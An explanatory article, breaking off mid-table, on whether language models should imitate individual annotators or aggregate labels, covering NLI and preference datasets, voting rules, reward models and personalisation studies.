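# Imitating individual annotators instead of an aggregate label: the case for annotator-specific alignment and its open problems

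## From many annotators to one label

Annotator-specific alignment means training a language model to answer as one particular person would, matching that person's judgements and often their written reasons. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from very large amounts of text and then from human judgements about which answers are correct or good. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, though companies also call them labelers, raters or trainers. Several annotators often judge the same item, and they often disagree. Developers usually merge their answers into one aggregate label, so the model learns what the group tends to answer but not which annotators disagreed.

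### What annotators do

科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, follows a former marketing writer who lost her work to AI and then joined Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. A single task took hours. On her next project, she rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, for instance on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Developers pay for such work because few activities can be checked automatically. A test can show whether a program runs, but not whether advertising copy is any good. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI also uses human trainers.

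Researchers also need annotators for testing, because they score a model by comparing its outputs with human answers to the same items. Language models have taken over part of this role. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) report that language models are widely used as annotators and as judges of other models' outputs. The test they propose for justifying the replacement of human annotators still requires a modest set of human annotations.

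Much of the research discussed below uses natural language inference (NLI). The annotator reads a premise, takes it as true, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 such pairs, starting from photo captions. For a tenth of the pairs, four annotators added their labels to the one from the pair's author. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling costumed woman with an umbrella, and the hypothesis says she is happy and wearing a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Neutral is easy to defend, since the premise doesn't specify the costume. A reader who assumes the most likely scene might still choose entailment, but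 the vote for contradiction is harder to explain.

Chatbot developers rely more on preference comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the recipient. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and none of them seems to have made a mistake. The example comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the comparisons, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the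 chatbot to produce high-scoring ones.

### Merging the answers

The simplest way to merge answers is majority vote. Bowman and colleagues gave a pair a "gold" label if at least three of the five annotators chose it. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs. No answer reached three votes on 2% of them, and the team left those pairs out of its experiments. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced the MultiNLI collection, kept the same rule. For rating scales, researchers usually average the ratings instead. Zhang and colleagues describe majority vote as standard for reward models.

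Majority voting reduces errors to the extent that annotators make them independently, because two out of three annotators then seldom make the same mistake. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that individual labelers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, while the most common answer among three labelers agreed with them on 77%. Random answers would agree on 50%. Voting therefore improved the labels if the researchers' answers are the right standard, which a critic of aggregation would dispute. Agreement was not much higher in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time.

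A plain vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to account for differences in reliability without an answer key. In their medical example, several doctors record a patient's history, their records differ, and nobody knows the true response. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's. It uses these answers to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when a given category is correct. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each category for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

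Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with two categories. Category 1 applies to 20% of items and category 2 to 80%. Two annotators answer "1" and a third answers "2". If the truth is 1, the three give these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1; if the truth is 2, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each set by how common its category is gives

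- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Dividing each result by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 0.11, even though two of the three annotators chose it. The probability is low because the annotator who disagreed is the most accurate of the three and category 1 is rare.

Dawid and Skene estimate a small profile of each annotator's habits. This resembles annotator-specific modelling, but they use the profile only to correct for those habits when inferring an item's label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) points out that such models assume one hidden true label per item, so they attribute any disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguity in the item.

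A soft label avoids that assumption. The researcher keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer and trains the model to output those proportions. For the woman with the umbrella, the shares are 0.6 neutral, 0.2 entailment and 0.2 contradiction. With only five annotators the shares are coarse, since a share moves by 0.2 when one annotator changes their answer.

### Three things a model can imitate

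A model can therefore aim to predict the aggregate label, the distribution of labels, or an individual annotator's labels. For example, take an item from *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which four annotators wrote a reason for each label. The premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints because its marginal costs are very low, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

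| Annotator | Answer | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral | The premise gives only the low end of the price |
| 2 | contradiction | The premise has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 |
| 3 | neutral | The premise gives no maximum price |
| 4 | entailment | A piece of newspaper costs 5 dollars |

A model of the aggregate should output "neutral", the most common choice, though if a label needed more than half the votes, the item would have none. A model of the distribution should output 0.5 neutral, 0.25 contradiction and 0.25 entailment. An annotator-specific model should output "contradiction" for annotator 2, with the reason that cents are not dollars, and "neutral" for annotator 1, with the reason that the premise sets no upper limit. A label together with its reason is a label-explanation pair. Annotators 1 and 3 gave nearly the same pair here, so this item alone would not distinguish them.

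*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a public competition for models of disagreement, scored predictions of the label distribution and of each annotator's label as separate tasks. In one of its NLI examples, two annotators answered entailment and two answered neutral, so a majority vote is tied even though each person gave a definite answer. Anyone who can predict all four answers can also compute the distribution and the vote. The individual answers can't be recovered from the distribution, or soft label, because it doesn't record who gave which answer.

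At least a month after answering the newspaper item, the four annotators reviewed all the answers to it, without names attached. Annotator 4 rejected their own entailment answer, and annotator 2 rejected their own contradiction answer, although annotators 3 and 4 found the contradiction answer reasonable. A model that faithfully copied annotator 2's first answer would therefore reproduce one that annotator 2 no longer accepts.

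### From disagreement to variation

For a long time most researchers treated disagreement between annotators only as error. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a longstanding practice of assuming that each item has one true answer and blaming disagreement on confusing tasks or on inexperienced, uninformed or biased annotators. In the routine that Passonneau and Carpenter set out, project leaders wrote guidelines, had two or more people label a sample, measured agreement, and revised the guidelines until agreement was high enough. They then considered one annotator per item sufficient. The MultiNLI team labelled 1% of the validation items themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for each match. This was a sensible precaution, since Bowman and colleagues had caught some workers guessing at random, but it also rewarded thoughtful workers for guessing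 what the researchers thought.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked this practice. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, among them that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help and that experts do better. Their evidence came largely from medical text. One sentence links gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to a disease of the connective tissue. Some annotators saw a cause and others a side effect, and experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed either. More precise guidelines removed disagreement, but Aroyo and Welty found no gain in quality, because annotators had to make choices they might not believe in. They concluded that disagreement "is not noise but signal", because people agreed on clear sentences and gave varied answers on vague ones. The distribution of answers became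 stable only at about 15 workers per sentence, far more than the four or five who label a typical NLI item.

However, their signal was mainly about the sentence. They classed workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and with most other individuals, a measure that treats someone with a stable but unusual view much like someone who clicks at random.

The term "human label variation", which most later work uses, comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). It covers differences between annotators' answers that have valid reasons, whether because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain or several answers are correct. It excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. She also urged researchers to publish every annotator's labels.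 At the time, aggregation was still the most common practice, and even papers that proposed new methods mostly tested them against the majority's answer.

This criticism led to perspectivism, an approach in which researchers treat differences between annotators as information and keep them in the data and the model. Xu and Jurgens review more than 110 works and trace the move from estimating one hidden truth to predicting each annotator's answers. Some models have a separate output layer for each annotator, while others learn a numerical profile of each person, which scales better to thousands of annotators with few labels each.

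Researchers disagree about how far this should go. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that it depends on the task. If annotators count how often the name Susan occurs in a document, an answer that differs from the others is a mistake. If they identify sexist language, they must draw on their own beliefs, and their differences belong in the data. NLI is hard to classify this way because it resembles logic, yet people still disagree about it. Bowman and colleagues had noticed that one cause is whether readers assume two sentences describe the same event. A boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if there was a single sinking. Two careful annotators could make different assumptions and apply them consistently. Fleisig and colleagues doubt that any clear set of tasks is free of such subjectivity.

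### Tools for measuring and training

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 NLI items. One answers entailment, neutral and contradiction 50, 30 and 20 times, the other 40, 40 and 20 times, and they agree on 68 items. If each had assigned the same answers to items at random, they would agree on an average of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the items. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas between 0.31 and 0.41 over the whole dataset for each pair of the four annotators in the newspaper example. When one answer dominates, kappa can be low even if agreement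 is high. Two annotators who each answer neutral 95 times in 100, and who agree on 90 items, get a kappa of about −0.05.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can use embeddings to measure how similar two explanations are, or to train a classifier that predicts who wrote each one.

The easiest way to make a model imitate someone is to put in-context examples in its prompt, i.e. several items with that person's answers, followed by the new item. This leaves the model unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on the person's items and answers, adjusting the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make those answers more probable. Storing a separate copy of a large model for every annotator would take a lot of space. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving the original weights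 alone and training a small add-on called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a typical adapter might hold about 65,000. Chen and colleagues train one adapter per annotator.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point and needs no separate reward model. Developers normally choose the better response, but Chen and colleagues choose the target annotator's own answer and reject another annotator's answer to the same item, which may be just as valid.

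## Deciding whether to imitate a person or the group

Training a model to reject another annotator's valid answer makes sense only if the target annotator's own answer is worth having. Merging answers discards information about people who are regularly outvoted and about why anyone answered as they did. It also removes errors and needs far less data from each person. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the task. Some of the best measurements date from November 2026.

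### People who lose the vote

Suppose an annotator disagrees with the majority on 20 of 100 items. A model that predicts the majority perfectly mispredicts this annotator's label on all 20. More training on majority labels can't fix this, and testing against them won't reveal it, because the model already scores 100% on them.

How serious this is depends on why the annotator disagreed. If most of the 20 answers were slips, the annotator would probably side with the majority when asked again, and the majority vote corrected them. If the annotator would answer the same way again, the model has failed to learn a view the annotator holds. Researchers need repeated answers, or an analysis of variance, to tell the two cases apart.

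Fleisig and colleagues warn against confusing statistical bias with prejudice, a mistake that makes such views easy to dismiss. An annotator whose answers lie far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community a text is about may know more about it than the other annotators, in which case the average could be the prejudiced answer. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work in which aggregated judgements agreed disproportionately with white annotators.

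*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tests whether people consistently oppose the majority or mostly share its tastes to different degrees, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The models represent faces, artworks and other items by their positions on a few shared dimensions, and each person by the weights they put on those dimensions. One version lets people differ only in how strongly they weight a dimension, while another also lets them reverse it, so that a person can like what most people dislike.

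For faces, it was enough to let people differ in how strongly they held the population's preferences. Among 2,501 people rating attractiveness, the population average correlated at 0.590 with a person's ratings, and a model that had seen 20 of that person's ratings reached 0.622. For artworks, the gain from 20 ratings was 0.092, almost three times as large, and letting a person's preferences run opposite to the population's improved predictions further. On the dimension from abstract to figurative art, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population.

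That 28% is specific to one set of raters, since the share was much smaller when other people rated the same artworks. Low agreement also doesn't reliably indicate where reversals occur. Shared preferences were weakest in the jokes dataset, yet allowing reversals hardly improved predictions there.

For chatbots, *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared each user's ranking of language models with the aggregate ranking. By one measure the correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near or below zero. With Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess, the correlation was 0.43. Such a large difference between measures is a reason for caution. A ranking built from one user's votes is noisy, which lowers the correlation even for users who share the general view.

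### A majority without a reason

Merging annotators' answers can also produce an inconsistent set of answers that no annotator gave. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in 2002. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions it as one way naive aggregation goes wrong.

For example, three annotators might review a chatbot's reply and all accept the rule that the chatbot may send a reply if and only if it is accurate and harmless.

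| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator follows the rule that accurate, harmless replies should be sent, but the majority's answers break it. Most annotators find the reply accurate, most find it harmless, and most vote against sending it. A model that learns the majority's answer to each question therefore learns to withhold replies that it also classifies as accurate and harmless, and it cannot explain the decision in a way that fits all three labels.

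This contradiction isn't necessarily rare. Suppose each of three annotators finds a reply accurate with probability 0.7 and harmless with probability 0.7, all independently. The majority then answers yes to both questions with probability 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.615. Each annotator votes to send the reply with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the majority votes to send it with probability 0.485. The difference, 0.13, is the probability of a contradiction, about one reply in eight. Real annotators' answers are correlated, so the true rate could be quite different. The contradiction can't arise when there is only one question per item.

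Developers who want one answer can avoid the contradiction in two ways. They could collect votes only on accuracy and harmlessness and apply the rule themselves, but then the chatbot sends a reply that two of three annotators would withhold. Or they could keep only the final vote and use the reason given by someone in the majority, but annotator 2's reason is that the reply is harmful, which the other two deny. A model of annotator 2 can give that reason without contradicting itself. This is an advantage when the model has to explain its judgements, though developers with a model of each annotator would still have to decide whether to send the reply.

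### The same answer for different reasons

Annotators who agree on a label can still have different reasons for choosing it. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked 48 people to label 122 NLI items and explain their choices, collecting at least ten explanations per item. In about 13% of the resulting dataset, LiveNLI, annotators chose the same label for very different reasons.

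In one item, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction for different reasons. One reasoned that the speaker is talking about winter, not summer, and the other that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. The labels alone don't show that these annotators could easily disagree on a similar item. If the hypothesis were that the speaker is sick of Mondays, the first annotator's reasoning would still support contradiction, but the second's would not.

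Still, the finding supports annotator-specific models only if each annotator reasons consistently across items, and a difference on one item can't establish that. The annotators labelled 29 items each on average, which is not many for identifying how one person habitually reasons.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) found in the same data that annotators chose just one label in 83% of responses, although the instructions let them choose several if they felt uncertain. When an item's soft label is half neutral and half contradiction, it is therefore usually because some people chose neutral and others chose contradiction, each without reservation. Training a model to output that even split makes it appear uncertain when few of the annotators were.

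### A voting rule that nobody chose

A reward model usually learns from prompts, responses and choices, but not from information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity.

The standard method gives each response a score u and assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

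P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If annotators have different preferences, no single set of scores describes them all, so training produces a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this compromise ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by how often it beats the alternatives on average. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

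An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows what this can lead to. Twenty-three people rank three responses:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Fifteen people prefer C to A and 10 prefer C to B, so C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, while B wins 24 and A wins 20. A reward model trained on these comparisons would rank C highest, although only six people put C first and 13 of the 23 prefer B to C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, would choose A. Developers who train on anonymous comparisons have adopted one of these rules, probably without knowing it. With a separate model for each person, eight people would get A, nine B and six C.

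Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users rate an answer 5 without the grant information and 4 with it, while the other 20% rate it 1 without the information and 10 with it.

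- average with the information: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2
- average without it: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

Including the information is better on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor omitting it, so the chatbot learns to omit it. No method can always recover the average ratings from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The same paper points out that giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

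An annotator-specific model avoids this trade-off by giving different answers to different students, but a model given the student's family income would avoid it too. The result therefore supports recording whatever causes people's choices to differ, and recording identity is only one way to do that. The case for merging is stronger when annotators differ only through random variation of the same kind for every response, because the anonymous ranking then matches the ranking by average rating.

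### Why the group is often the better target

The oldest argument for combining judgements is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If each annotator is independently right with probability 0.7, a majority vote of five is right with probability 0.837, and a vote of eleven with probability 0.922. If annotators are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. At 0.4 each, a vote of three is right with probability 0.352, and a vote of eleven with probability 0.247.

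The theorem's weak point is its assumption that labelers err independently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a vote among three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but three independent labelers should have reached 81%. The shortfall suggests that labelers tended to make mistakes on the same comparisons.

When a question has a right answer, imitating one person also means imitating that person's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found six responses in LiveNLI whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences, and a vote would discard such answers.

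But high agreement doesn't prove that a right answer exists. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked so hard on agreement between annotators that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

The more practical objection is that most people provide little data. One popular dataset of emotions in text has 82 annotators, who labelled between 3 and 4,800 items each. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much a personal model adds in practice. They split each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

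r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of a prompt x and response y, and V holds a few directions along which responses can differ. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a model of the population, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal deviations contributed.

The personal parts did not measurably improve accuracy. The test used 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model picked the user's preferred response 64% of the time, and the new shared part added three percentage points. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and even the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons gained nothing from them. For new users, adding a personal part based on five comparisons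 lowered accuracy by about one point compared with the shared part alone. The result was the same on PRISM, a dataset with 1,029 users and far fewer comparisons per user.

Eldagla and colleagues may have found no personal preferences because their method couldn't detect them, so they tested it on artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. Each user's own direction predicted 91% of that user's choices, while a single shared direction predicted 52%. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have found strong preferences of this kind, but users may still have weaker preferences or ones that the embedding doesn't represent well.

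This seems to conflict with Higashi's finding that 10 to 20 judgements are enough to improve predictions for one person, but the tasks are very different. A rating on a scale carries more information than a choice between two responses. A taste for abstract art also applies to almost every artwork, while a preference about chatbot responses may depend on the question. It would be rash to apply either result to a new task without testing it there.

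Results for labelling tasks are also modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared models trained on majority labels, soft labels or individual annotators' labels to detect sexism in several Arabic dialects. In 16 comparisons with majority training, the alternatives never reliably changed the score on the usual accuracy measure, and they reliably changed overall alignment with the annotators in only five. The training method had a clearer effect on which comments received predictions close to the annotators' views.

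Some people benefit from personalisation much more than others. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), chatbots wrote some responses with a profile of the user and some without. Expressive users preferred the profile-based response 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%, but silent users only 39.5%. Chatbots tended to write shorter responses when they had a profile, and the chatbots that shortened their responses most did worst, so length may explain part of the losses. An average over all users would have hidden that profiles helped some groups and hurt another.

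### When a distribution or a few groups will do

Many uses of annotators' disagreement don't require knowing who disagreed. A moderation team that wants to send contested comments to a human reviewer needs only the predicted share of annotators who would object.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons favored the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, with no labels showing which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. The team's alternative predicts a spread of possible scores for each response, and the spread is wider for responses that divide opinion. Ranking responses by the low end of that spread penalizes the divisive ones. This cut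 the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

Grouping like-minded annotators is a compromise for cases where individual views matter but each person has labelled too little. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) computes Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, groups annotators who agree with each other, and takes a vote within each group. In Nigerian Pidgin, eleven annotators form three groups. Across 40 datasets covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, the paper reports better results than with either majority labels or individual models. But it scores the final predictions against majority labels, so the gain shows that groups help a model predict the majority and leaves open how well they represent their members.

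Grouping also works best when people fall into distinct groups. The weights of Higashi's raters varied continuously from a strong preference for figurative art to a preference for abstract art, so any boundary would have separated people with nearly identical tastes.

### A test for choosing the target

The nature of the task settles some cases before anyone collects data. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from observable facts, through patterns that guidelines can define but that leave room for reasonable disagreement, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs. For observable facts the aggregate is the right target, ideally with a correction for annotators' reliability. For the other two kinds, a developer can work through these questions:

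1. Can the system give different people different answers? A writing assistant can, but a website has to either remove a comment or keep it. If there can be only one answer, predicting individuals is useful mainly as a way of combining them by a rule that the developer has chosen openly.
2. Does anyone need to know who disagrees? If the aim is to flag contested items or to act cautiously on them, a distribution is enough.
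3. Does the model have to give reasons? If so, each label and its reason should come from the same person, because the majority may not have a coherent reason.
4. Does a model of the person predict that person's new answers better than the alternatives do?

The fourth question requires an experiment. The developer sets aside some of the person's answers and predicts them with a model of the aggregate, a model of that person and a model of some other annotator. The other annotator's model is included because training on any individual's data might help for reasons unrelated to the person's own views. In the experiments by Eldagla and colleagues, a user's own model beat another user's by 40 percentage points for the artificial users and by about zero for the real ones. If the person's own model predicts best only for annotators with a lot of data, groups are a sensible choice for the rest.

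The comparison has to cover all of the person's answers, including those that match the majority's. For the annotator who disagrees with the majority on 20 of 100 items, a perfect model of the majority predicts 80 answers correctly. A personal model that gets 10 of the 20 dissenting answers right does better on those items, where the majority model gets none. But if it also makes 12 mistakes on the other 80 items, it predicts only 78 answers correctly in total, so the majority model still imitates this person better.

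## Collecting judgements and reasons that can be traced to one person

A developer can compare a model of one person with a model of the group only if the dataset records who gave each answer. A code such as "annotator 3" is enough, as long as it refers to the same person in every session.

Annotators also need to judge the same items. If one person labels news articles and another labels film dialogue, a classifier can tell them apart by topic alone, and any difference in their labels may come from the texts. Each person has to judge many items, too. A habit that affects one answer in ten will appear about 30 times in 300 answers but only about twice in 20, which is too few to learn from.

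Annotators should judge some items again after a delay, so that researchers can separate slips from firm views. Measuring self-agreement precisely takes many repeats. If someone gives the same answer to 20 of 30 repeated items, their true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%.

Finally, the person who chose the label should give the reason for it, preferably while choosing. Weber-Genzel and colleagues point out that explanations added to a dataset later may not reflect the original annotators' reasons. Chen and colleagues report that few public datasets identify each annotator consistently, have annotators label the same items, and include a reason for every decision. Their own experiments use two such datasets, with four annotators each.

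### VariErr, step by step

One of the two is VariErr, the source of the newspaper item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew its 500 NLI items at random from ChaosNLI, a collection of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so disagreement is more common in VariErr than in ordinary NLI data.

Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author labelled the items independently. They could choose more than one label for an item, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. Each of them spent about 26 hours, or three minutes per item, and together they produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

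The second round was the anonymous review in which annotators 2 and 4 rejected their own answers to the newspaper item. All four annotators judged whether the reason in each pair, including their own pairs, made sense for its label. They could answer yes, no or "I don't know". They made 7,732 judgements on 1,933 pairs, at about 28 seconds per judgement.

In one item, the premise is that students of human misery can savor its sadness and futility. The hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is.

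| Written by | Label | Reason, in short | Verdict of 1 | Verdict of 2 | Verdict of 3 | Verdict of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | entailment | "Can savor" implies delight | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1 | neutral | It is unclear whether they will be delighted | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | neutral | They may be delighted or tortured by it | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | contradiction | To savor is to understand, not to enjoy | no | no | don't know | no |

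Annotator 1 rejected their original answer, neutral, and accepted annotator 2's answer, entailment. Annotator 4 withdrew their answer, contradiction, which rested on a misunderstanding of "savor". Annotator 2 stood by entailment and annotator 3 by neutral, and each rejected the other's answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own reason for it, so neither entailment nor neutral counts as an error here.

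Annotators did not label the items again in the second round, so it provides only limited evidence about self-agreement. Annotator 1 might have answered neutral again if shown only the two sentences. Reading annotator 2's reason may have changed annotator 1's mind, and people may also accept a reason because they recognise it as their own.

The data also has gaps where annotators answered "I don't know". They did this 331 times in the first round, and the team left these answers out of the second round. This probably explains why only 194 of the 300 items that Chen and colleagues used for training have explanations from all four annotators. A model trained on the remaining answers can't learn when a person would decline to choose.

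*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) lists the backgrounds of its four annotators, three Chinese master's students aged 22 to 25 and a German postdoctoral researcher aged 33. If the postdoc labels differently, nobody can tell whether age, nationality or training is responsible. Sarumi and colleagues gave their model these details along with each annotator's identity, but in a group this small the details serve only as a second identifier for the same person. The details also make annotators easier to identify, which matters for consent.

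### More people, fewer answers from each

The competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues used VariErr alongside three other datasets that keep annotators' identities.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Items | Answers per person | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | NLI | 4 | 500 | about 483 | yes |
| Par | paraphrase | 4 | 500 | 500 | yes |
| MultiPICo | irony | 506 | 18,778 | about 186 on average | no |
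| CSC | sarcasm | 872 | 7,036 | 32 or 40 | no |

Par, which Chen and colleagues call R2, consists of 500 pairs of questions from Quora. Four annotators scored every pair from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases) and wrote a short reason. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. Because they all scored the same pairs, researchers can check whether a person tends towards high scores or avoids the ends of the scale. But they scored each pair only once, so researchers can't check whether the person who gave 5 would do so again. Par and VariErr also have only four annotators each, which is too few to show how common any way of judging is.

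MultiPICo covers many more people. Its annotators read a post and a reply from Twitter or Reddit, in one of nine languages, and decided whether the reply was ironic. About five people judged each exchange. If the annotators were split evenly between languages and received exchanges at random, two people working in the same language would have only about 14 exchanges in common, too few to measure reliably how much they agree. The annotators also answered only yes or no, without giving reasons.

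To build the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC), described in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked 188 people to imagine talking to a friend or colleague called Steve and to type what they would say. In one situation, Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they don't own a plant. After replying to every situation, participants rated how sarcastic their own replies were, from 1 to 6. Four or six outside raters then rated each participant's replies.

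Each outside rater saw only one author's replies. A rater who gives high scores may be quick to see sarcasm or may have been given a sarcastic author. Comparing raters of the same author separates these explanations, but raters of different authors can't be compared this way because they have no replies in common. Also, 32 or 40 ratings are not many for learning one person's habits.

Authors' ratings of their own replies are valuable because authors know what they meant. Authors classed 31% of the replies as sarcastic, and outside raters classed 34%. These similar totals don't show that the two groups picked the same replies.

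Some preference datasets also keep annotators' identities, including Community Alignment and PRISM, on which Eldagla and colleagues tested their personal models. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, by Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, introduces a dataset of about 3,000 individual expert scores of business ideas on criteria such as novelty and market size. They built it to study whether an automatic judge should follow the consensus or model each expert.

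### Recording how a person decides

A label with a one-sentence reason leaves out most of what happened while the person was deciding. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to capture more of it in *PERSONAJUDGE*. Their 32 annotators were professionals from an in-house team, and each began with ten practice items. In one task, annotators chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses, and in the other, the more harmless. They could also choose "neutral" in either task. Each task had 700 conversations and 21 annotators, who judged 100 conversations each, for a total of 4,200 judgements across both tasks. Ten people did both tasks, so researchers can check whether their habits carry over from one to the other.

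While an annotator worked, the interface logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, pauses and keystrokes. Afterwards, the annotator watched a replay of the session and explained aloud how they understood the conversation, weighed the responses and reached a decision.

| Average time per item | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
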